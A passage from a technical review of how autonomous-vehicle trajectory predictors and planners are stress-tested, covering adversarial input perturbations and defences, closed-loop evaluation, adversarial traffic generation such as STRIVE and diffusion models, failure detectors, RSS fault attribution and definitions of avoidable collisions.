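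These results are compatible with the large errors after late detections, since losing a frame or two is quite different from losing the whole history. But missed frames can lead to the loss of the whole history. Pham and colleagues also ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator and added four vehicles in the next lane. The share of frames that took too long rose from 13.8% to 23%. The tracker dropped vehicles that it had not detected for over a second and treated them as new, with no history, when they reappeared. The resulting poor forecasts made the car replan repeatedly until it stopped permanently, although it could have changed lanes safely.

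### Could these inputs occur on the road?

The main objection to attacks on predictors is that the altered inputs may never occur. The limits on speed and acceleration exclude impossible paths but not very unlikely ones. A path can stay within three standard deviations on every quantity and still switch between speeding up and braking every half second. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their altered paths change acceleration unusually often. Unlike AST, their search also does not favor likely paths. *DTP-Attack* adds that limits set by hand do not capture the complexity of real vehicle dynamics.

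Zhang and colleagues reply that a small fraction of normal trajectories look the same. Their own attempt to detect altered paths partly supports this. A detector that flagged large variations in acceleration caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of the normal ones, so jerky driving is common in their data. Still, a jerky driver won't necessarily follow one of the paths that mislead the predictor.

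Their test with smaller shifts is a better argument. ADE on Apolloscape still rose by 86% when no position was moved by more than 0.2 metres, and a tracker could easily be wrong by that much. Random tracking errors would rarely combine in the worst possible way, and a constant error would not create a false drift, because it moves every position equally. But the result shows that large prediction errors don't depend on strange driving.

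Bahari and colleagues searched for real roads resembling the bent ones they had generated. They took 20,000 map samples each from New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, retrieved the closest matches and ran the predictor on them. It failed on real roads in all four places. Such roads therefore do exist, though the matches were only partial and a handful of examples doesn't show how common they are.

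An inaccurate forecast from an altered track may still be reasonable. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large enough alteration may change what the past track means. In the earlier example, a car that drifts left at 0.4 m/s may well be starting to change lanes, so it is reasonable to predict a lane change even if the driver then straightens out. A failure after a shift of 0.2 metres is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the predictor than a failure after a shift of 1 metre.

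The objection mostly does not apply to missing maps and late detections, because engineers have seen both happen. It is still uncertain how often they happen and how severe they are.

### Defences

The usual defence is to train the predictor on altered inputs. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines this with extra variation in the training data. Zhang and colleagues added random shifts during training and smoothed the tracks. They tested this defence against attacks that took it into account, which is a fairer test.

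| Defence | Result on altered inputs | Result on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, attacks in training | Performance 46% better | Performance 3% worse |
| Zhang and colleagues, random shifts and smoothing in training | Error 26% lower | Error 11% higher |
| Zhang and colleagues, smoothing of suspicious tracks only | Error 12% lower | Error 6% higher |
| Bahari and colleagues, LaneGCN trained on bent roads | Off-road forecasts in 46% of scenes instead of 66% | No change in ADE or FDE |
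| Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, MultiPath++ trained without maps | Error of 1.81 m instead of 2.30 m | Error 16% higher |
| Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, MultiPath++ trained with wrong headings | Error of 1.31 m instead of 20.70 m | Error 0.75% lower |

Most of these defences lose some accuracy on normal inputs, and Hagenus and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. This loss matters because nearly all inputs are normal. If one track in 10,000 were adversarial, the detector that Zhang and colleagues used would raise about 2,700 false alarms for every 10,000 tracks, and smoothing the flagged tracks would make many forecasts slightly worse to improve one.

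Wrong headings were the most striking fault and the easiest to fix. Training on late detections helped less consistently. It cut MotionCNN's error from 3.96 to 1.75 metres, but MultiPath++'s only from 2.49 to 2.40. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that a retrained predictor can still behave erratically when its input contains a fault that was not in its training data, and they think it is probably impossible to list every fault in advance.

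## Testing predictor and planner together in simulated traffic

Suppose a trajectory predictor twice forecasts that a car in the next lane will stay in the middle of that lane, 3.5 metres to the left of the ego vehicle's path, and both forecasts are wrong by 2 metres after three seconds. In the first case, the other car has moved right, so the centres of the two cars are only 1.5 metres apart sideways. Each car is 1.8 metres wide, so they collide if they are level with each other. In the second case, the other car has moved left, and the gap between the cars has grown from 1.7 to 3.7 metres. An open-loop test gives both forecasts the same final displacement error, as with the two forecasts for the pedestrian at the curb, although only the first error is dangerous.

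### Does the car drive better when forecasts are accurate?

Da and colleagues found the weak relation between ADE and driving performance in closed-loop runs, where they connected several predictors, one at a time, to the same planner. Their scenarios came from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city traffic, and the planner received six predicted paths for each road user. They calculated how strongly each predictor's accuracy correlated with the driving score across scenarios. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

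| Predictor | Accuracy (low ADE) and driving score | Accuracy and collisions | New metric and driving score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTR | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| AutoBot | −0.37 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Wayformer | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Surprisingly, the first column shows that the car tended to drive worse in scenarios where the forecasts were more accurate. Accurate forecasts are unlikely to be the cause, because each correlation compares different scenarios, and some are harder than others. In a queue at an intersection, everyone moves slowly, so forecast errors in metres are small, but the ego vehicle has to keep stopping and starting. On an open road, misjudging a speed of 15 m/s by 10% produces an error of 4.5 metres after three seconds, even if nobody gets in the way. The other results fit this explanation, since accuracy was correlated with slower and jerkier driving but had almost no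 relation to collisions.

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a more accurate predictor would improve the driving. To find out, a tester would have to compare different predictors in the same scenarios.

The new metric in the last column combines accuracy with the spread of the predicted paths. If $P_c$ is the probability, estimated by a neural network, that a scene is critical,

$$\text{score}=P_c\cdot\text{spread}-(1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE}.$$

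At a busy intersection, the metric mainly rewards a predictor for covering many possible manoeuvres, and on a quiet road it mainly rewards accuracy. Its correlation with driving score is positive for all three predictors, which Da and colleagues count as a success. But the correlation is weaker than ADE's and accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving scores. A tester could predict driving scores better by assuming that a higher ADE means better driving, though it would be absurd to choose a predictor that way. Spread alone had a correlation with driving score of about −0.6 for two predictors and +0.6 for the third, so it is not reliably good or bad either.

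### Finding the errors that matter to the planner

Planners commonly choose a path by calculating a cost, a number that rises with danger, discomfort and delay. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, use this cost to separate harmful errors from harmless ones:

1. The predictor supplies a number of possible paths for another road user.
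2. The planner calculates the cost of its own plan for each of these paths.
3. As the road user moves, the detector calculates the cost again from the observed position.
4. If this cost is higher than all or nearly all of the predicted costs, the detector raises an alarm.

In the example with two cars, the predicted costs might lie between 2 and 4, because every predicted path stays in the next lane. If the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, the cost might jump to 9, which triggers an alarm. If it moves away, the cost might fall to 1, and the detector ignores the error.

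Formally, the detector looks for observed costs in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted distribution. It has only $M$ samples of that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top begins. If it raises an alarm whenever at most $n$ samples lie above the observed cost, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With $p=0.05$ and $n=0$, this limit is $0.95^M$, which drops below 5% at 59 samples. The limit for missed alarms is 1 minus the same number, or about 95%, so the mathematics can give a strong guarantee against false alarms or missed alarms, but not both.

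In practice, the detector did better than these limits suggest. Farid and colleagues tested it with Trajectron++ in 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset and closed-loop simulator for planners. They inspected plots of 2,568 forecasts and labelled 3.5% of them as harmful errors. The table shows three of the detectors they compared, each at its best setting:

| What triggers an alarm | False alarms | Missed harmful errors |
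|---|---:|---:|
| Planner's cost much higher than predicted | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Low time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Observed movement unlikely under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last detector considers only how wrong the forecast was, so it is the closest to an ordinary accuracy test. Of roughly 90 harmful errors, it would find 68 and raise more than 1,100 false alarms. The cost-based detector would find 83 with about 210 false alarms, a large improvement but still two or three false alarms for every harmful error it found. All these figures come from the settings that worked best on this dataset. When Farid and colleagues used the formula to limit missed errors to 5%, the detector missed 13.9%. The formula guarantees the detection of costs in the top 5%, but the people labelling the data had a broader idea of harm.

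The detector also misses wrong forecasts for anything the planner's cost function ignores. If the function ignores a motorcycle behind the car, a wrong forecast for the motorcycle won't raise the cost. The detector generally misses needless braking too, because the observed cost is lower than predicted when the predictor wrongly forecasts that a pedestrian will step into the road.

Farid and colleagues designed the detector for use in a moving car, but it can also sort recordings. On collision-free data from human drivers, it flagged 5.4% or 6.4% of cases, depending on the setting, while the likelihood detector flagged 58.5%. In one of the flagged cases, the predictor had forecast that a pedestrian at a crosswalk would stand still, but she walked quickly towards the car.

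### STRIVE: changing recorded traffic until the car crashes

Recordings contain few dangerous situations, so testers also generate them. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presents STRIVE, a system that tests prediction, planning and control together and assumes perfect perception. STRIVE takes an eight-second recording from nuScenes, keeps the first two seconds and changes how the other vehicles move in the remaining six.

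The method makes these changes using a learned model of traffic. A neural network represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers. A second part of the network converts the lists for all vehicles into accelerations, and a simple model of steering converts these into positions, so no car can slide sideways. The network also learns from recordings how probable each list is, given the map and the vehicle's past, so the tester doesn't have to supply the probability model that AST requires.

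STRIVE then adjusts the lists to bring another vehicle closer to the ego vehicle. To do this efficiently, it needs to calculate how a small change to the lists would affect the distance, but it can't do so through the planner, which is a black box. It therefore uses a stand-in for the ego vehicle inside the traffic model. STRIVE repeatedly runs the real planner in the altered traffic, fits the stand-in to the planner's path, and uses the stand-in for the calculation. At the end of the search, the stand-in's path differed from a rule-based planner's path by 1.23 metres. The search took six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

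The search doesn't choose an attacker in advance. If $d_{i,t}$ is the distance between vehicle $i$ and the stand-in at time $t$, each vehicle receives the weight

$$\delta_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-d_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j,s}e^{-d_{j,s}}}.$$

If three vehicles are 3, 5 and 10 metres away at a given moment, their weights are 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.001, so the search mainly pulls in the nearest one. The search also penalises improbable driving, collisions between other vehicles and leaving the road. But it multiplies each vehicle's penalty for improbable driving by 1 minus that vehicle's total weight, which leaves the nearest vehicle with only 12% of the full penalty. The vehicle that causes the crash therefore has the weakest check on its realism. Rempe and colleagues found that a large penalty made collisions hard to produce, because the model's training data contained none.

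Some collisions are unavoidable, for example when several cars squeeze the ego vehicle from all sides. STRIVE runs a second optimisation to remove these. It keeps the other vehicles on their paths, searches for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe, and discards the scenario if it finds none. It found a safe path for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions. But the search uses the other vehicles' actual motion over all six seconds, while a planner has to act on forecasts. If a car swerves at the last moment, the only safe path may be to change lanes two seconds before the swerve, when there is no visible reason to. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

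Finally, STRIVE groups the collisions by the other vehicle's direction and heading relative to the ego vehicle at impact. Rempe and colleagues used ten groups and looked at examples from each to name them. Head-on collisions were the most common, and collisions from behind were the most likely to have no safe path. The groups also helped diagnose the rule-based planner, which can't change lanes. Most head-on and rear collisions happened with every combination of settings they tried, which suggests that the planner needs a new ability rather than better settings.

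STRIVE searched only the recordings that looked likely to produce a useful collision, fewer than 500 of the 1,200. In these, the rule-based planner's collision rate rose from 1.2% to 27.4%, and about 24% of the searches produced a collision for which a safe path was known. Rempe and colleagues also built a simpler attack that changes one car's acceleration without a learned traffic model. Where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's attacking car accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

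### Steering a diffusion model towards conflict

Several newer systems generate traffic with diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded paths, and a neural network learns to remove it. To create new traffic, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until plausible paths remain. A tester can steer this process with an "energy", a number that is low when the traffic poses the desired challenge. Between steps, the program shifts the unfinished paths slightly to lower the energy. As the network removes more noise, it pulls the paths back towards ordinary driving.

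If $q(x)$ is the probability of a path under the trained model and $E(x)$ its energy, the steered process aims for

$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. At $\beta=0$, the result is ordinary traffic. At $\beta=2$, a cut-in that is 1,000 times rarer than staying in lane becomes equally likely if its energy is about 3.5 lower. Practical methods only approximate this distribution.

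*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to one vehicle at a time in nuPlan. For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared sideways distance between that vehicle and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. A car 3.5 metres away scores 12.25, and a car in the middle of the lane scores 0. For braking, the energy penalises the vehicle for travelling farther than a gradually slowing car would. Neither term rewards a collision, so whether one happens depends on the planner. A third term, for intersections, does create a conflict by steering the vehicle towards where the ego vehicle will be a little later. Steering it towards the ego vehicle's current position often caused abrupt or unavoidable crashes.

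Pal and colleagues tested an existing planner, Diffusion Planner, and their own variant of it. They selected 25 scenes by hand and combined a cut-in with braking:

| Planner | Score, ordinary traffic | Score, adversarial traffic | At-fault collisions, ordinary | At-fault collisions, adversarial | Attacker's deviation from real driving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.5 | 67.3 | 4% | 23% | 0.38 |
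| New variant | 84.7 | 54.0 | 4% | 26% | 0.36 |

The new variant did better in ordinary traffic but lost more than twice as many points under attack. The collision rates differ by 3 percentage points, less than one scene in 25, which is too little to tell the planners apart. In the cut-in and braking scenes, both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the attacker, which is more useful for a developer to know than the collision rate.

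The last column compares the attacker's speed, acceleration and jerk with ordinary driving, and lower values are better. Pal and colleagues say the values are similar to those of an earlier system, SafeSim. They give no value for vehicles simulated without steering, so it is hard to judge how far 0.38 is from normal.

### More collisions or more realistic traffic

A tester can nearly always cause more collisions by accepting less realistic traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own diffusion system, E², with five others on nuScenes. E² uses time to collision to identify a few vehicles whose interactions look critical, and steers only those towards a conflict. The realism score measures how closely the traffic's motion statistics match real data, and higher is better.

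| System | Runs with a collision | Realism score | Runs with a vehicle off the road |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| DiffScene | 31.4% | 0.73 | 0.38% |
| Safe-Sim-opt | 37.1% | 0.74 | 0.26% |
| CCDiff | 39.9% | 0.70 | 4.11% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
| E² | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

Among the five older systems, traffic is most realistic in the one with the fewest collisions and least realistic in the one with the most. E² breaks this pattern, which suggests that choosing the right vehicles to steer can partly avoid the trade-off between collisions and realism. In a separate experiment, steering randomly chosen vehicles caused collisions in 28.6% of runs, compared with 53.6% when the full selection method chose them. STRIVE's collision rate of 51.3% here is nearly twice the 27.4% that Rempe and colleagues reported, so collision rates from different papers are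 not comparable.

Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed the steering within E². With only the term that keeps driving plausible, 3.6% of runs ended in a collision. Adding the term that rewards conflict raised this to 51.4%. With the conflict term alone, the collision rate reached 87.9%, but the share of runs with a vehicle off the road rose from 0.10% to 1.44%.

The realism score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73 with this last change. Its description suggests that it pools all the vehicles in a scene, in which case one car driving absurdly among twenty would barely affect it. Pal and colleagues measured the attacker separately, which is more informative.

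Hard limits are another way to keep traffic realistic. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, choose the attacker's path from 32 candidates produced by a trajectory predictor, without a diffusion model. With no limits, 96.2% of attacks succeeded, and 58.8% involved excessive acceleration. With traffic rules and physical limits, 92.4% succeeded, so the limits seem to lower the success rate only slightly. But 13.0% still broke the limit on acceleration and 19.4% the limit on sideways acceleration. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' description of the limits as filters that reject any path that breaks them. Some of the successes may depend on manoeuvres that the filters should have removed.

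### Traffic that reacts and traffic that replays

Replayed traffic can't respond to the ego vehicle, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, a car behind may drive into it. Reactive traffic can slow down, but its behaviour depends on the simulator's rules.

Pal and colleagues scored their two planners in both kinds of traffic, without an attacker. These are the results for the versions with the most training data:

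| Test set | Replayed: Diffusion Planner | Replayed: new variant | Reactive: Diffusion Planner | Reactive: new variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Val14 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Test14 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 79.4 |
| Test14-hard | 75.4 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 65.9 |

Both planners scored lower in reactive traffic than in replayed traffic on every test set, even though reactive drivers can make way. A likely reason is that both planners learned by imitating human drivers. In a replay, the surrounding cars leave the same gaps they left for the human driver, while nuPlan's reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and may leave different ones. The ranking of the two planners also reverses between replayed and reactive traffic on all three test sets. On each set, though, the planners are less than half a point apart in one of the two kinds of traffic, so a second training run might change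 the order.

Sometimes the ego vehicle itself replays a recording, which makes an attack much easier because the vehicle cannot brake or swerve in response. Wang and colleagues caused a collision in 92.6% of scenarios with a replayed ego vehicle, but in only 39.0%–47.4% with three controllers that react. Allowing the search up to five more attempts, each using information about how the controller had escaped, raised the range to 51.8%–55.4%. STRIVE similarly caused collisions in 43.7% of searches against a replayed ego vehicle and 27.4% against the rule-based planner. A success rate of over 90% may therefore mean only that the ego vehicle could not react.

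The attacker can also be fixed or reactive. A finished STRIVE scenario is a fixed set of paths that a developer can rerun exactly. Pal and colleagues' attacker replans as the ego vehicle moves, so the ego vehicle is less likely to escape by chance. But two planners may then face different attacks, which makes them harder to compare.

### Training on the failures found

Developers can use the collisions to improve the planner. Rempe and colleagues first adjusted the settings of their rule-based planner on ordinary traffic, then on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenarios. They tested each version on scenarios that they had held back:

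| Version of the planner | Collisions, ordinary scenarios | Collisions, generated scenarios | Impact speed, generated scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuned on ordinary traffic | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on both together | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

Tuning on ordinary and generated scenarios together prevented some collisions in the generated scenarios, but it made ordinary driving worse, and the remaining collisions happened at higher speeds. The third version uses a neural network to recognise danger and switch to a second group of settings, which preserved performance in ordinary driving. The evidence is probably thin, because the percentages for generated scenarios would fit a test set of just 35, with 24, 18 and 19 collisions for the three versions.

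Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, reconstructed recorded scenes in 3D, put a vehicle on a collision course and calculated a path that would avoid the collision. They then trained camera-based planners to imitate these paths, using 100 generated scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. On a separate closed-loop benchmark, the collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. Another, UniAD, improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed loop. SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after two of the five rounds of training, and Theocharous and colleagues reported that version. If they used the same benchmark to find the peak, the reported result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

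Guo and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. After they trained a lane-following planner on its failures, collisions in the scenes used for tuning fell by 100% under mild attacks and 43% under stronger ones, but collisions in separate scenes fell by only 30% to 37.5%. Testing only mild attacks in the tuning scenes would have missed the remaining collisions.

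The effect on comfort is less clear. Guo and colleagues report that the planner's average acceleration in the separate scenes fell by 98% and 131%, and conclude that it drove more cautiously. But the size of an acceleration can't fall by more than 100%. The percentages in their chart measure improvement over the original planner, so the negative values may mean that acceleration rose and comfort got worse.

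Part of the gap between tuning scenes and separate scenes comes from overfitting, where the planner learns the details of particular situations instead of a general skill. Another problem with fixed scenarios is that the search timed the attack for the old planner. Suppose an attacker crosses the ego vehicle's lane between 4.0 and 4.8 seconds after the start, and the old planner reaches that point at 4.4 seconds. A new version that drives 10% slower arrives at about 4.9 seconds and passes safely, perhaps without predicting the crossing. A new search could delay the attacker by half a second and cause the same collision. Even scenarios held back from training have this weakness if the search generated them against the old planner.

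Old failures are still useful as regression tests, which check whether a fault that developers have fixed comes back. An independent test needs recordings that were not used in training and a new search for failures of the new planner. All variants of one recording also have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set, as Theocharous and colleagues arranged, or the test will contain near copies of the training data. If developers look at the test results and adjust the planner again, those scenarios become training material too.

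## What miss distance shows about safety and what it leaves out

A pass with a larger miss distance can be more dangerous if the car is moving faster. Suppose one self-driving car passes a pedestrian at 2 m/s with 0.8 metres to spare, and another passes her at 15 m/s with 1.5 metres to spare. By miss distance, the slow pass is the closer call. But if she had stepped into either car's path when it was 5 metres away, and the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², its stopping distance would have been $v^2/(2\times 7)$, which is about 0.3 metres at 2 m/s and 16 metres at 15 m/s. The slow car would have stopped with more than 4 metres left, while the fast one would have hit her at about 12 m/s.

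Such a score can still guide a search, which uses it only to choose which run to vary next. But the score is misleading when read as a measure of how safe the car is.

### What a gap in metres leaves out

Miss distance leaves out closing speed, which is the easiest omission to repair because time to collision already includes it. But neither measure includes how long the car had to react. Suppose a car travelling at 11 m/s passes 1 metre from a pedestrian in two runs. In the first, she is in plain view for four seconds before the car reaches her, which is enough time to stop. In the second, she comes out from behind a parked van only 0.7 seconds before the car reaches her. The car covers 7.7 metres in that time but needs 8.6 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so no planner could have stopped it before it reached her.

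Distance does not measure injury either. Every collision has a gap of zero, whether the car bumps someone at walking pace or kills her. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car has 56 times as much at 15 m/s as at 2 m/s. Taking speed into account can change which planner looks better. The planner that Rempe and colleagues tuned on generated crashes had a quarter fewer collisions in such scenarios, but at higher speeds. By a rough calculation, each collision had about 75% more energy, so total collision energy rose even though there were fewer collisions.

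The score also leaves out who was in danger. The crosswalk experiment measured only the distance to the nearest pedestrian, so a car that stops 1 metre from one adult scores the same as a car that stops 1 metre from a school class. The score also misses harm that doesn't require a close approach, such as a stationary car blocking an ambulance.

Miss distance also depends partly on luck. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulated what would have happened if its human safety drivers had not taken over from the software. It warns that such simulations predict what could have happened, not exactly what would have. A simulated near miss might have been a collision if the other driver had been distracted, and some simulated collisions might not have happened. Suppose a pedestrian notices an approaching car and steps back nine times out of ten. Over ten runs, the same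 driving would produce about nine near misses and one collision, and the gap in any single run would depend on her attention as much as on the planner. Waymo suggests giving each possible outcome a probability, which would separate the effect of the planner from the effect of her attention, but the tester would then need a model of how often people are distracted.

### Who caused the collision

Miss distance falls the same way whether the car drives at the pedestrian or the pedestrian walks into the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the crosswalk experiment because AST tended to find collisions the car could not avoid, and to keep finding the same kind.

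To judge the car's behaviour, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If everyone followed the rules, no collisions would occur. The central rule sets a safe distance. For a car that follows another at speed $v_1$ while the car ahead travels at $v_2$,

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left(0,\;v_1\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_1+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_2^2}{2B}\right).$$

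This formula describes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at $B$. The follower speeds up at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b$, the minimum rate that the rules require.

The safe distance depends heavily on the response time. In one of the paper's experiments, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.1 m/s, and another follows 17 metres behind at 12.5 m/s. With the paper's RSS settings ($b$ and $B$ at 0.7 times gravity, $a$ at 0.1 times gravity) and a response time of one second, the safe distance is 17.3 metres, so the follower is slightly too close. With a response time of zero, the safe distance is 2.4 metres. Corso, Du and colleagues used zero because their simulated car has no built-in delay, and they warn that industrial users should choose these parameters with care.

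RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. If the distance along the road became unsafe last, the car must brake at a rate of at least $b$ once its response time is over. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, the car must stop moving sideways. A car that obeys these rules has behaved properly even if a collision follows.

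Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time steps. In the penalty for runs without a failure, they replaced the distance to the pedestrian with the share of improper steps. They assumed that improper driving makes a collision more likely and meant this change to guide the search. But the printed formula subtracts 1,000 points times the share, so a run without a failure scores 200 points lower if 20% of its steps are improper than if none are. That would push the search away from improper driving. The formula may be a misprint, and 200 points is small compared with the fixed penalty of 10,000.

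A neural network was trained with each reward in a simulation of a crosswalk with one pedestrian. Each network then generated 1,000 sequences of disturbances, and those that ended in a collision were kept. With the ordinary adaptive stress testing reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the responsibility-sensitive safety reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the time steps.

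Part of this result follows from the new reward, which did not count any other collision as a failure. But the result also shows that the car had failures of its own, which plain AST mostly missed. The 25% figure means less than it seems to because it depends on when the simulation starts. One second of improper driving is 25% of a four-second run but 10% of a ten-second run.

In one example found with the ordinary reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove by. The car had behaved properly, since it had slowed down and was not moving sideways. In an example found with the RSS reward, the car did not stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso, Du and colleagues call this a much more relevant failure and say the car was clearly to blame, but they trace it to sensor noise, which the search controls. RSS can show that the car should have braked, but not whether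 the driving rule or the positions the car received were at fault.

They dealt with repetition in a separate experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians. To compare two failures, they cut each path into the same number of pieces, took the average position of each piece and averaged the distances between matching pieces. The search then received a larger reward for failures whose paths were far from those it had already found. Each version of the search returned 25 failures:

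| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lead car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Following car comes too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary search returned the same useless result 25 times, a pedestrian approaching a car that had stopped well before the crosswalk. When the search was also rewarded for variety, ten of its 25 failures pointed to weaknesses in the driving rule. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, because the search was rewarded for finding different paths, not different causes. For example, a pedestrian takes a very different path when walking into a stopped car from the left than from the right, but a developer learns nothing from either collision. Combining this reward with the RSS reward would probably help, but Corso, Du and colleagues left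 that for later work.

### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A car can be able to prevent a collision even when it is not at fault. For example, a driver with a green light can often brake for someone who runs the red. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues therefore asked whether different driving would have changed the outcome.

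They tested a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. In one scene, an oncoming car turned across the ego vehicle's path (a right turn, as the scene follows Japanese traffic rules). In the other, a car came from the side. Nishiyama and colleagues trained 50 driving policies for the other cars, combined each with 300 starting arrangements, and so ran 15,000 simulations per scene. After each collision, they followed these steps:

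1. Rewind the simulation to two seconds before impact.
2. Try 100 other combinations of three planner settings. If any of them prevents the collision, better settings could have avoided it.
3. If none does, hand the ego vehicle to a cautious policy, which considers 30 random actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted chance of a collision. If this works, a different planner could have avoided the collision.
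4. Otherwise, count the collision as unavoidable.

The other cars respond to the changed driving instead of replaying their old paths. Nishiyama and colleagues ran everything twice, once with 50 policies that drive in similar ways and once with 50 that differ:

| Scene and other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the cautious policy | Unavoidable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
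| Turning car, similar drivers | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 (28%) |
| Turning car, varied drivers | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 (10%) |
| Crossing car, similar drivers | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 (48%) |
| Crossing car, varied drivers | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 (34%) |

In the crossing scene, varying the drivers' styles raised the number of avoidable collisions from 12 to 155, so a test with one style of driver would have missed nearly all of them. The other 80 of the 235 collisions were unavoidable. The paper describes this share as about one quarter, but it is about a third. In some of these collisions, a car left its course and headed straight for the ego vehicle.

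In one avoidable collision, the car ahead stopped suddenly in the middle of a turn. The self-driving car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because its planner considers only vehicles within a certain angle and that angle was too narrow. A wider angle should have prevented this collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues point out that it could also change how the car drives elsewhere.

The count of avoidable collisions depends on the length of the rewind. The simulated ego vehicle drives at no more than 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², so a two-second rewind gives it exactly enough time to stop from full speed. A car that travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs slightly more than two seconds, even if it reacts instantly, so the same rewind could miss some avoidable collisions. Making 100 attempts can also inflate the count, because some may succeed by luck. If each new combination of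 settings had a 2% chance of avoiding the collision through a small change in timing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 succeeded. STRIVE's search for a safe path has a similar bias, since it uses the other vehicles' future movements.

Other tests define "avoidable" quite differently. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks only at free space. A collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres to the side or more room ahead than

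$$\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5\ \text{metres}.$$

At 15 m/s, this is 18.8 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and the car covers the extra 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. The rule also needs the car to have had enough room at only one moment, so a collision after a sudden cut-in may count as avoidable because the road was clear just before. In the driving simulator CARLA, 39.8% of the collisions with the simulator's built-in autopilot counted as avoidable under this rule, compared with 84.1% of those with a learned controller.

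*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if the camera and the lidar both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact, or about 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. By this rule, a collision with a pedestrian who appears from behind a van 2.5 seconds before impact is unavoidable. But at 3 m/s, the speed the paper gives, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in less than a metre.

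A third standard counts a collision as avoidable if a skilled and attentive human driver could have prevented it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) concludes that the result depends strongly on which model of a human driver the tester chooses. A share of avoidable collisions is therefore meaningful only alongside the rule used to calculate it, and readers can't rank planners by comparing shares from different papers.

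### Counting near misses in place of crashes

Even a list of avoidable collisions from a simulator doesn't show how often a car will crash on the road. Real crashes are too rare for traffic engineers to estimate that rate quickly, so they also count less serious events that they expect to correlate with crashes. They call these surrogate safety measures, though researchers who study automated vehicles usually call them criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) traces the approach to work by Hayward, Hydén and Allen in the 1970s.

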